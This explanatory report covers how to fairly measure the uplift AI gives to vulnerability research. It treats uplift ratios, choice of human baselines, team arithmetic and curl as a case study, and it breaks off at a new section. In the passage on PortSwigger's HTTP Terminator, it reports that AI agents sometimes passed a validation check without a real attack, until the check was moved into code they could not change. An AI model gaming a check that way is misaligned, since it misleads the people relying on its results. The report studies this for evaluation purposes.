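# Measuring how much AI helps security work: fair comparisons with human experts and teams

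## What an uplift claim compares

In computer security, uplift is the difference between what people or organisations achieve with AI and what they would have achieved without it. Uplift became a practical question in 2026, when AI developers and software makers began to report vulnerabilities that AI models had found, first by the dozen and then by the thousand. These counts cover only what was found with AI, and do not show how many of the same flaws skilled people with ordinary tools would have found for the same money.

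### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. The glossary definition from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. An exploit is a method or piece of code that uses a vulnerability, and many vulnerabilities never lead to a working exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

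A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Security workers used fuzzers long before generative AI, along with static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in source code without running it. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system in order to report its weaknesses. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, its purpose is to learn whether testers can use vulnerabilities to compromise an application, its data or the resources around it. A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its products.

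### Capability, uplift and productivity

Headlines about AI and hacking tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether an AI system can do the task at all (capability), whether people achieve more when they have it (uplift), and whether each dollar buys more (productivity).

Two studies from RAND, a policy research organisation, produced very different results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for the UK AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The estimated uplift in completing a whole attack was generally not statistically significant. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models. (An agent is an AI model that runs tools and takes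 many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.) *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in all. This demonstrates the agent's capability and makes a large uplift for novices very plausible, since someone who can install the program can now leave the work to it. But RAND did not repeat the randomised comparison with the agent, and both the models and the way of using them had changed between the two tests.

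A capability score can also mislead in the other direction. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people each had eight hours to carry out the same penetration test, half of them with an AI agent. Those with the agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, and those without it averaged 5.6. The same agent working alone produced 22, but it never reached a machine on the internal network, where 13 of the 20 assisted testers obtained findings. The agent therefore looks stronger or weaker than the people using it depending on which result is used.

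The averages in that study give a ratio of about 2.7, at equal time. Productivity asks for equal money, and the assisted testers used a paid model on top of their eight hours. Two ratios make the idea exact. Let V₁(B) be the number of validated findings that a team with AI produces for a full cost of B, and V₀(B) the number that a team without generative AI, but with the ordinary tools of the trade, produces for the same sum. A validated finding here is a reported vulnerability that someone has reproduced and accepted as real, distinct and in scope. Full cost takes in failed runs, setup, supervision and the checking of reports. Then

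equal-budget ratio = V₁(B) / V₀(B).

Alternatively, fix the result and let the spending vary. If C₁(v) and C₀(v) are the full costs at which the team with AI and the team without it reach v validated findings,

equal-output ratio = C₀(v) / C₁(v).

A value above 1 favours AI in either case, but the two ratios agree only if findings rise in proportion to spending. They usually don't, because teams find the easy bugs first and later ones cost more. Suppose that findings on both sides grow with budget B as Bᵃ, with a between 0 and 1. An equal-budget ratio of r then corresponds to an equal-output ratio of r^(1/a). If a = ½, a team without AI that finds 10 vulnerabilities for $100,000 needs $400,000 to find 20. If a team with AI finds 20 for $100,000, AI has doubled the output of a fixed budget and cut the cost of a fixed output to a quarter. Both the twofold and the fourfold gain accurately describe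 the same data, so an uplift claim has to include which ratio was used and the budget or output at which it was measured.

The equal-budget ratio is undefined if the unassisted team finds nothing with budget B, and the equal-output ratio is undefined if that team could not reach v at any budget. In either case, the honest choice is to report the plain numbers.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, work out the cost side for an AI search:

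cost per validated finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N_c × π_s).

C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports, C_V is the cost of validating them, N_c is the number of candidates, and π_s is the share that prove to be genuine vulnerabilities. Findings can be expensive even when candidates are cheap, because a low π_s shrinks the denominator while people still have to check every report. Pesoli and colleagues likewise conclude that publicized candidate counts with a few examples can demonstrate capability but cannot establish cost-effectiveness. A productivity claim also needs the same calculation for the people who would otherwise have done the searching.

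### What a surviving bug proves

The most familiar argument for skipping that calculation rests on the age of the bugs. Their age is poor evidence that AI surpasses most humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though that may well be true. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash any machine that answers over TCP, the internet's basic connection protocol. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it in a search of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced early access to the model for selected organisations, cites bugs that survived decades of human review and says AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and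 exploiting vulnerabilities.

The bug's 27-year survival shows that nobody found it and got it fixed with the effort people actually spent on that code, and the size of that effort is unknown. Suppose an expert who reads the relevant code for a week has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw. After ten such weeks, there would be about a 60% chance that the bug was still there (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), whether those weeks were spread over one year or 27. A funded team that put in sixty weeks would have about a 95% chance of finding it.

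Experts have probably put little effort into finding vulnerabilities in much of the world's software. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that a "scarcity of elite attention" has protected software as much as sound engineering has. Skilled people will study something as dull as font rendering if it helps them attack a web browser, because browsers are valuable and prestigious targets, but they leave large parts of less glamorous software unexamined.

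A flaw in font code is the best counterexample to the argument from age. Coopersmith (2014), in *X.Org Security Advisory*, reported the flaw in a font library belonging to X.Org, the graphical display software of many Unix and Linux machines. It had been in the code since 10 May 1991, and on some systems it could give an ordinary user complete control. Someone found it more than 22 years later by running cppcheck, a free static analyser, on the source. The fix added a length limit to one line. Apparently nobody had run such a tool on that file before and followed up the warning, and nobody took the discovery as evidence that cppcheck had overtaken human experts.

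Even the claim that nobody had found an old bug may be too strong, because offensive research groups, contractors and brokers have searched mature code for more than two decades and do not publish everything they find. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a bug's age shows only that it remained unpatched in the public code.

A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, is a better example because there is some record of the effort to find it. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools called fuzzers had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues trace the flaw to a counter that collides with a reserved value only when a single video frame contains 65,536 slices. Real video uses a handful, so a fuzzer making random changes to ordinary files could run the line indefinitely without triggering the error. This is decent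 evidence that the model found something that the fuzzing done on FFmpeg could not. It is much weaker evidence of an advantage over human reviewers, who also missed the flaw, because we don't know how many hours they spent on that part of the code.

Selective reporting also makes uplift claims harder to assess. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, called the published cases a "highlight reel" and noted that outsiders could not tell how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. A comparison with people would also need to count the bugs the model missed, including those a human team would have caught.

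After fixing 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had seen no bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher." It had also found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model cannot. Mozilla was therefore claiming parity of capability, meaning that people and the model can find the same kinds of bugs.

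Mozilla's statement of parity could be true whether the model raises or lowers productivity. If a set of bugs costs $200,000 in specialists' time and the model finds the same set for $2,000, including checking, the equal-output ratio is 100. If the model needs so many runs and so much checking that the total cost is $400,000, the ratio is one half. Mozilla's post gives reason to expect a ratio well above 1, since it describes expert reading of source code as slow and limited by a shortage of experts, but it does not measure the ratio.

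Hindsight can also make a bug seem much easier to find than it was. An engineer who reads a finished report can often see how a good colleague might have found the same bug. But uplift depends on what people would have found on a given budget by a given date, which is a smaller set than what they could have found.

### The case for looking past the baseline

Someone might accept all of this and still think that demanding a baseline misses what is important. Carlini and colleagues observe that constantly audited code has lost nearly all its trivial bugs, so whatever remains is hard to find almost by definition. Capable people, some with a great deal of money to gain, have examined OpenBSD and the major browsers for years, and their work amounts to a kind of baseline, though an uncontrolled one.

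The same researchers reported thousands of further vulnerabilities that they believed to be of high or critical severity, and in a May 2026 update Anthropic described an effort to scan thousands of open-source projects. An equal-budget comparison is unrealistic at this scale because it assumes that money can buy expert hours at the going rate, and there are too few experts to hire for thousands of projects at once. Without AI, much of that code would realistically not have been searched.

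This argument is right about importance. A flaw that lets strangers crash servers needs fixing whoever found it, and defenders have no good reason to wait for a controlled trial before patching. The argument is weaker as a claim about uplift, because its two halves rest on different software. Discoveries in famous, heavily audited programs are the best evidence about difficulty, but the large totals also include projects that may never have had a serious audit. Almost any method can find many bugs in a first search of neglected code, as cppcheck did. A total that combines the two kinds of software cannot show that AI is finding hard bugs at the same rate as easy ones. Using "no search" as the baseline is legitimate where it is realistic, but it measures what the world gained from the scan, not how AI compares with skilled people at the same work.

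### Which decisions need the comparison

A manager choosing between another analyst and a larger allowance for AI models needs to know what each would add to the existing team. Someone with $100,000 to spend on model usage, more fuzzing machines, an outside penetration test or higher bounties needs equal-budget figures for all four. A firm that has promised to bring a product up to a fixed standard needs the equal-output ratio. Risk assessors also need a comparison, because they study how much harm AI adds beyond what attackers could already do. They have little to work with. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found that AI's cyber capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to measure them, and that there was no widely accepted framework for evaluating them.

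Other decisions don't require an uplift estimate. A maintainer who has a reproducible report of a serious flaw should fix the flaw. A volunteer project offered a free scan only has to judge whether the reports will be worth the time it takes to read them. A vendor planning how many people it needs to handle incoming reports needs a forecast of how many reports will arrive.

Gains to attackers need a different baseline from gains to defenders because the two sides have different goals. A defender wants to find as many flaws as possible, but an attacker, as Mozilla notes, needs only one. Going from 10 validated findings to 20 doubles a defender's output but may not help an attacker who needed a single way in. A first finding can give that attacker a way in, even though it adds little to a defender's total. The natural measure of an attacker's gain is therefore the chance of at least one successful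 intrusion into a given target, along with the time and money it takes.

An attacker's alternatives without AI are different too. They include phishing, stolen passwords and exploits for publicly known flaws, which Pesoli and colleagues describe as often cheaper than developing a new zero-day. A fair baseline has to allow all of these and specify who the attacker is. The RAND trial studied people below expert level. On its easiest attack, novices gained 18 percentage points in completion from AI, compared with 5 for technically trained participants, though Aguirre and colleagues present this as limited evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that a threat model state its assumptions about the attacker's tools and skill.

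*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks the attacker's side down further, into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results. In the simplest version, expected harm is the product of the four:

H = N × f × p × h.

If AI raised N, f and p by half each and left h unchanged, expected harm would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5³), even though no attacker's chance of success had risen by more than half. A trial that gives people a fixed task and counts successes can estimate the change in p, but it cannot measure how many people take up hacking because AI has made it feasible. If the trial's target is passive, the estimate of p may also be too high for the real world because, as Sperisen and colleagues caution, attack-only tests leave out whatever defenders gain from the same models.

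## Choosing the people, their tools and the size of the team

The first step in designing a comparison is to choose its arms, the groups of people or systems that attempt the same task under different conditions. Five are useful in security work: experts with ordinary tools, experts with AI, agents alone, a human team, and an older or cheaper model in the same harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its output. Few studies have the resources to run all five arms, and which ones to include depends on the research question.

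| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Experts with AI and experts with ordinary tools | Uplift |
| Agents alone and experts with ordinary tools | Whether agents could replace the experts at this task |
| Experts with AI and agents alone | What people still add |
| A human team and a single expert | What extra people find without AI |
| A new model and an older one in the same harness | What the newer model adds |

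The last row matters because developers often change the model and the harness at once. If a new system finds 30 vulnerabilities and last year's model finds 25 in the same harness, the newer model adds only five.

### Why a contest does not measure uplift

The RAND trial compared people who had AI with people who did not, whereas *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared agents with professionals. The second kind of comparison does not measure uplift, although its results are easily mistaken for it. Suppose an expert and an agent each find ten vulnerabilities in the same program. Their equal scores do not show whether they found the same ones. If they did, giving the agent to the expert may save time but adds no findings. If there was no overlap, the two together could find 20.

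Comparing the bugs that the expert and the agent each find helps, but it doesn't show what they would do together. The expert might point the agent at a promising component, or spend a day chasing its false leads. In Yu and colleagues' penetration test, the agent outperformed unassisted testers by much more than testers with its help did.

A contest comes closer to measuring uplift when an organisation intends to hand the whole job to agents. Even then, people have to set up the agents and check their reports, so the side with AI consists of the agents and those people.

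### How skilled the people should be

"Human expert" covers people with very different abilities, so evaluators need to choose a skill level before they recruit. Three levels are enough for most purposes. A novice knows computing but has never looked for vulnerabilities professionally. A typical professional tests or reviews software for a living, and is the person most organisations would hire. An elite researcher has repeatedly found serious flaws in well-defended software of the kind under test. The kind of software matters because someone who is excellent at attacking browsers may be ordinary at testing a payroll website.

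How much AI helps can depend on the participants' skill level. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours as they did reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. With a language model to consult, novices understood the software about twice as fast and reached the level of experts, but the experts' own gain was negligible. An average over all 48 people would have hidden this difference. The experiment measured understanding rather than vulnerabilities found, and an agent that does the searching itself might help experts more than a model that answers their questions.

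The right level of expertise also depends on what the baseline is for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits questions about people in general, but in vulnerability research it would find almost nothing, and almost any agent would look very good by comparison. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, is a better model for security. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

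Job titles and years of experience are weak evidence of skill. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, an older Berkeley dissertation, describes a study in which researchers hired 30 people to review the code of a web content management system with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. The reviewers' effectiveness was low overall and varied a great deal, and neither experience nor education correlated with it. But with only 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to reach conventional statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of either.

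A work sample is a better entry test. Candidates could spend half a day on a small program with known flaws, without AI and with their screens recorded. The organisers should count false reports as well as real ones, because the reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A public record of credited bugs is useful too, though a recent record may partly reflect the candidate's AI tools. The entry score should not also be used as the baseline, because people who pass a hard test were partly lucky that day and on average will do somewhat worse on the next target.

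### What "unassisted" people may use

The group working without AI needs its fuzzers, static analysers, scanners and debuggers. Otherwise, an AI agent that launches a fuzzer gets credit for every crash the fuzzer finds.

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such tools can matter. Five researchers and 63 graduate students applied four techniques to OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Two of the techniques were exploratory testing, in which people probe the running system as they see fit, and scripted testing, in which they follow test cases written in advance. The other two used automated tools, one kind to attack the running system and the other to analyse its source code.

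| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Found per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 2.22 |
| Scripted manual testing | 37 | 32 | 0.69 |
| Automated testing of the running system | 23 | 17 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis of source code | 823 | 142 | 1.17 |

The techniques together found 1,033 distinct vulnerabilities, 822 of them found only by static analysis. Most of those were minor, but static analysis also found 142 of the 329 more severe ones. A human arm without analysers would have missed nearly all of those 142, even though exploratory testing found vulnerabilities almost twice as fast. The hourly rates come from coursework, so they are poor estimates for professionals. The median student had one year of industry experience, and most had done little security work.

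"Unassisted" work is getting harder to define. In the patching experiment *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), participants could use the web whether or not they had the AI assistant. That is realistic, but a search engine may now show an AI-written answer above its results, and many code editors and scanners have similar features. A study therefore needs a written list of permitted tools, and logs that show whether people kept to it.

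*TasteVal* gave people and AI systems the same AI coder but did not let the people use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A security study could likewise let both arms use AI to write scripts but let only one arm use it for the search itself. The study would then measure the uplift from AI in searching, which is probably smaller than the uplift in the whole job.

### The shrinking supply of people who work without AI

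An unassisted arm also needs people who can still work without AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives some idea of how fast habits are changing. Wordfence runs a bug bounty for WordPress, the website software, and in late November 2025 it began tracking whether researchers said they had used AI. In the first full week, researchers reported using AI in some form for 16% of submissions. By the spring of 2026, the share was about 66%.

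Wordfence argues that researchers have no incentive to misreport whether they used AI, because it pays the same for submissions made with and without it. That removes the financial motive, but some researchers may still hide their use of AI because they expect readers to be sceptical. "Some form" of AI also covers everything from tidying up a report to running an autonomous search.

These are shares of reports, not of people, so a few prolific AI users could raise them sharply. They also don't show that the number of reports without AI fell. The share of reports without AI dropped from 84% to 34%, so their number fell only if total volume grew less than about 2.5-fold (84/34). Wordfence puts the rise in volume since October 2025 at 453%. The two periods don't quite match, but the number of reports without AI may well have increased.

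A study that recruits only people who never use AI will soon have an unrepresentative sample, because some of them will be exceptionally good without it and others will be slow to adopt any new tool. Recruiting ordinary AI users and randomly assigning some to work without it avoids this bias, but people who have lost the habit of writing their own test scripts may do worse than they would have two years earlier. Paid practice without AI can reduce this handicap. Organisers should also record how much each person normally uses AI and check whether heavy users do worse without it.

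Alternatively, a study can measure a new model's uplift over current practice, using professionals with last year's model as the baseline. This baseline is realistic for an organisation that already uses AI and is deciding whether to upgrade. The uplift may be small even if AI as a whole has made a large difference.

### Conditions to set and report

A poor human baseline makes AI look better than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, compares it to testing a model without trying hard to bring out its abilities. Extra time, suitable tools and strong incentives can all raise people's scores. The following checklist applies that reasoning, and the practices above, to security:

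- **Recruitment:** the skill level, the entry test and its pass mark, and how many people applied, started and finished. If the weakest people drop out, the baseline rises.
- **Preparation:** the time people had to build the software, set up their tools and learn how the program works.
- **Hours:** the time each person actually spent searching, as well as the time allowed.
- **Pay:** the fee and any bonus. A flat fee rewards turning up, while a bonus per finding encourages effort but favours quick, easy bugs.
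- **Tools:** the permitted software with its versions, the computing budget, and the evidence that nobody in the unassisted arm used AI.
- **Instructions:** the scope, access to source code and reporting format, which should match what the agent receives, with any changes made for human readers.
- **Experience with AI:** for the assisted arm, the model and its version, and how long each person had practised with it.
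- **Scores:** every individual's result, under the same counting rules as the agent's, with a measure of uncertainty.

Human results are expensive to collect, and models change quickly. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners to identify the difficulties of running human uplift studies, and describes emerging solutions such as standardised task libraries and evaluation infrastructure with recorded versions. In security, these could let later studies reuse a careful human baseline, provided the bugs have stayed secret and the new model could not have learned the answers in training.

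### Teams and repeated runs

Organisations often have more than one person look at important software, so a single expert can be too weak an opponent for a large AI search. Suppose that each searcher has a probability p of finding a given bug, independently of the others. All n searchers miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2 and n = 5, this gives about 67%. In a program with 100 such bugs, each person would find about 20, the best of the five about 25, and the five together 67. An agent that found 40 would find far more bugs than any one member but fewer than the team. *TasteVal* uses the best of at least two people's attempts at each task as its baseline, which makes sense when each attempt produces one complete solution. In a search for bugs, people's findings add up, so the baseline for a team is the combined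 list with duplicates removed.

Real teams usually gain less than the formula implies, because the same bugs tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of noticing any given bug in one half of the set, and no chance of noticing the rest because none of the five has learned to look for them. The average p is still 0.2, but the team now finds 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%. Shared training and checklists have this effect, so five people from different backgrounds may find more bugs than five colleagues with better individual scores.

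The OpenMRS students give a rough idea of how much overlap can reduce the number of distinct vulnerabilities a group finds. They worked individually for three hours each, about 190 hours in total. At their average rate of 2.22 vulnerabilities an hour, they would have found about 420 if no two students had found the same one. They submitted 484 reports, which the researchers reduced to 185 distinct vulnerabilities by removing duplicates and reports that were wrong or that they could not reproduce. Elder and colleagues noticed that members of some student teams seemed to have divided the system between them, while members of others examined the same parts and reported the same bugs.

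If every hour of searching is equally productive, dividing the work helps only by reducing the time people spend learning the program. Without that saving, five people who each cover a fifth of the code five times as thoroughly also find 67%. Suppose each person has 40 hours and needs 20 of them to understand the full system, and searching for the other 20 gives the p of 0.2. If understanding a fifth of the system takes only four hours, each person has 36 hours left to search, and the team's chance of finding a given bug rises to about 87% (1 − 0.8⁹).

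When team members each review a different part of the code, nobody else catches what one person misses, and a flaw in how two parts interact may be nobody's responsibility. A sensible team might divide the code first and swap parts later. In *A security perspective on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) found initial signs that ordinary reviews in the Chromium browser project caught more security issues when more than two reviewers took part.

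The same arithmetic applies to agents, whose results vary from run to run. Kettle's *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026) tested whether models could reinvent an unpublished technique for detecting how a server alters incoming requests. The first wording of the question never worked, and a better one worked about 5% of the time. At that rate, an evaluator who runs the model once will almost always conclude that it can't do the task, but 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one success. Newer models given a hint succeeded 30% of the time, which gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five runs. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) describes a bug-hunting tool whose developers measure how often it finds a known bug over many attempts.

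A team of five people should be compared with as many agent runs as the team's full cost would buy, whether that is three or three thousand. Comparing one run with five people understates what the agent can do, and comparing the best of a thousand runs with one person overstates its advantage. More runs help only up to a point, because runs of the same model probably approach a problem more similarly than five people do. If the model never recognises a certain kind of flaw, repeating the run won't find it.

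Plotting distinct validated findings against the number of people or AI runs is a useful way to present both sides. If five people have searched separately, averaging the combined findings of all ten possible pairs shows what two people would have found. This doesn't work for people who collaborated, since their results depend on each other, so a study of real teamwork has to recruit several whole teams.

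### Who does which part of the work

Researchers need to specify the experts-with-AI arm in as much detail as the unassisted one. Kettle, the director of research at PortSwigger, which makes web-security testing software, built a system called the HTTP Terminator to discover new forms of a web attack called request desynchronisation. In this attack, two servers that handle the same traffic place the end of a request at different points, which can let an attacker receive responses meant for other visitors. The system divided the research between AI, ordinary code and a person.

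In PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), AI generated 30,000 distinct candidate attacks from 138 technical specifications split into 15,000 short fragments. Ordinary code then tested the candidates on live websites whose owners permit such testing and confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable systems.

Agents took over again to prove that the flaws had real consequences. At first they mistook normal server behaviour for a vulnerability, much as undertrained human testers do, and some passed the validation check without a real attack. Kettle moved the decision about whether an attack had worked into code that the agents could not change, blocked the remaining loopholes, and eventually had no false positives.

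The person contributed most at the follow-up stage, where one discovery suggests the next. The models made small connections well but struggled with larger ones. One model observed that some servers use the same code to read requests and responses, so rules meant for responses might also affect requests. Kettle confirmed that this was a general kind of weakness and wrote that "neither of us would have discovered it alone." While investigating another odd result, Kettle found a mistake in the testing code that had been blocking a whole family of candidates. Once the mistake was fixed, attacks the AI had invented months earlier began to work. Before then, the system's score would have been a poor measure of the quality of the model's ideas.

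None of this gives an uplift figure, because Kettle did not run the same project without AI, and few people know the subject as well. But it shows that the same expert and the same model could produce very different results depending on which of them does each stage. It also shows how much human expertise an "autonomous" system can contain, since Kettle based the system's design on a personal research method and four years of work on this type of attack. PentesterLab reports a similar experience at the security firm elttam, whose researchers found models much more useful once a person had identified a promising direction than when the models had to find subtle bugs on their own.

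A protocol for the assisted arm should therefore state who chooses where to look, who proposes possible flaws, who tests them and who decides what to pursue next. The organisers can leave these choices to the participants, which measures what professionals gain with their present habits. They can instead train everyone in one workflow, which measures what that workflow can achieve and may show a much larger gain. With enough participants, they can randomly assign half of the assisted experts to each approach.

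## Choosing the software to test and equalising the conditions

The organisers can have the people and agents search a program with planted bugs, an old version of a real program whose bugs have since become public, or current software that may contain undiscovered bugs. These targets support different conclusions, and the results also depend on how thoroughly others have already searched the code.

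### Planted, past and undiscovered bugs

Planting bugs gives the organisers an answer key. They need it to calculate recall, the share of the vulnerabilities present that a search finds, and can also use it to calculate precision, the share of the search's reports that are correct. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners, tested models against known cases of a web flaw that lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Anthropic's Mythos had a precision of 80% but a recall of only 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same precision and a recall of 23.5%.

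Planted bugs are less realistic, because the person who plants them can use only the kinds of mistake they have thought of, and the searchers know there is something to find. Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which players exploit planted weaknesses to retrieve hidden strings, are the least realistic form. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay by someone with a background in penetration testing, calls them much closer to puzzle-solving than to finding new vulnerabilities in a large codebase. A good score shows a searcher can find the planted kinds of flaw in programs of that size, but it is weak evidence that the searcher can find flaws in a browser with millions of lines of code. The set should also include some programs with no planted bugs, to show how often each side reports flaws that aren't there.

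Past bugs are real mistakes in real code, and they come with at least a partial answer key. Their main weakness is training-data contamination, meaning that a model may have read about the bug or its fix during training and recall the answer instead of working it out. Experts remember famous bugs too, but they have read far fewer reports. Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing bugs made public after the model's training cutoff and by blocking web access during the test. They can also compare scores on bugs made public before and after the cutoff. If a model finds 60% of the earlier bugs and 35% of equally difficult later ones, memory may explain much of the gap.

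Many tests on past bugs don't measure discovery. In CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, the model is given a description of each vulnerability and has to reproduce it. To test whether models could write exploits, Anthropic reused Firefox bugs that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. This was a large gain in exploitation, but the models did not have to find the bugs. Past bugs are also bugs that somebody found, so a searcher who finds half of them would probably find a smaller share of the bugs that everyone has missed.

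Testing on current software avoids contamination, since no model can have read about an undiscovered bug. It shows what each side can find in code that people use, but not what share of the bugs each side finds, because nobody knows the total. The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of that total. If one search finds 20 bugs, another finds 30, and 10 appear in both, the second search has found half of the first one's bugs. If its 30 bugs are also half of all the bugs, there are about 60 in total. This estimate is usually too low, because both searches tend to find the same easy bugs.

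### Audit history and the case of curl

A program's audit history is the record of who has already searched it for bugs, with which tools and how hard. Each search removes the bugs that were easiest to find. The audit history of curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, shows how much this can distort a comparison.

curl has about 176,000 lines of code and runs on billions of devices. Its developers had used fuzzers and static analysers for years before they tried AI. Daniel Stenberg (2026), its lead developer, writes that three AI-powered tools, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, then led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities.

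In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code for the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Three others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few false positives.

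Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Stenberg also thought that AI tools in general were significantly better than traditional analysers, and acknowledged that the first of these tools to search curl had more bugs to find, and easier ones.

Bug totals are a poor basis for ranking tools when developers have already fixed the bugs found by earlier searches. Suppose a program has 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones. Tool A finds 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, while tool B finds 95% and 50%. On untouched code, A would find 74 bugs and B would find 86. But if A goes first and the developers fix what it finds, only 8 easy bugs and 18 hard ones remain, and B finds about 17. If B goes first, A finds about 5. Testing on a heavily searched program therefore measures how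 well a tool finds bugs that earlier searches missed, rather than how well it finds the average bug.

The later results suggest that curl still had plenty of bugs to find.

| 2026 | Search of curl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 1 low-severity vulnerability, about 20 ordinary bugs |
| Late August | Mythos and Codex Security | Nothing further |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 reports, 6 of them low-severity vulnerabilities |
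| September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 high-severity vulnerability |
| October release | AISLE audit | 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities published |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 5 confirmed as low severity |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that some experts attributed the May scan's single finding more to curl's robust security than to the model's limits. Later discoveries weaken that argument. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, counted 18 vulnerabilities fixed in June. By November, the project had confirmed 81 that year, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. Some of these may have been in new code, since curl's developers make about ten changes a day, but one of the flaws fixed in June was 25 years old. The May scan probably missed a good deal.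 Nobody has published how many runs it used or what it cost, so it is a poor guide to what the model could have found with more effort.

The August results come closer to a direct comparison. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, stresses that Stenberg had publicly reported the other tools' empty results before AISLE ran its search. AISLE therefore could not have chosen the baseline afterwards, and curl's maintainers, not AISLE, judged the findings. But Fort is AISLE's chief scientist, and neither side's effort was fixed in advance. The six-to-zero score also measures what AISLE added after Mythos had searched the code and the developers had fixed what it found, so it does not show which would find more in the same untouched version.

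Three weeks later, on 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, notes that curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. If the flaw was already there in August, AISLE's search had missed something more serious than any of its six findings. AISLE did well again in October. It says it found 35 vulnerabilities and 160 other bugs in twelve months, and Stenberg confirms the 35 vulnerabilities.

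The November figures, from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, are hard to compare with either because Anthropic has apparently not said which model OSS Scanner uses, and because curl had raised its requirements for calling a bug a low-severity vulnerability.

The fairest way to compare tools on curl would be to give each one a copy from before any AI tool had searched it for bugs. When a reader suggested running Mythos on an older version, Stenberg left such comparisons to others. With an older version, though, the fixes are already public, and newer models may have seen them in training. Organisers who want both an equal start and undiscovered bugs can freeze the current version and let all sides search it at the same time, without seeing one another's reports.

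### Knowing where to look

Both sides also need to start with the same knowledge of where the bugs might be. The best-known dispute about this began in April 2026, when Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested whether small, cheap models could recognise bugs Anthropic had publicised as Mythos Preview's achievements.

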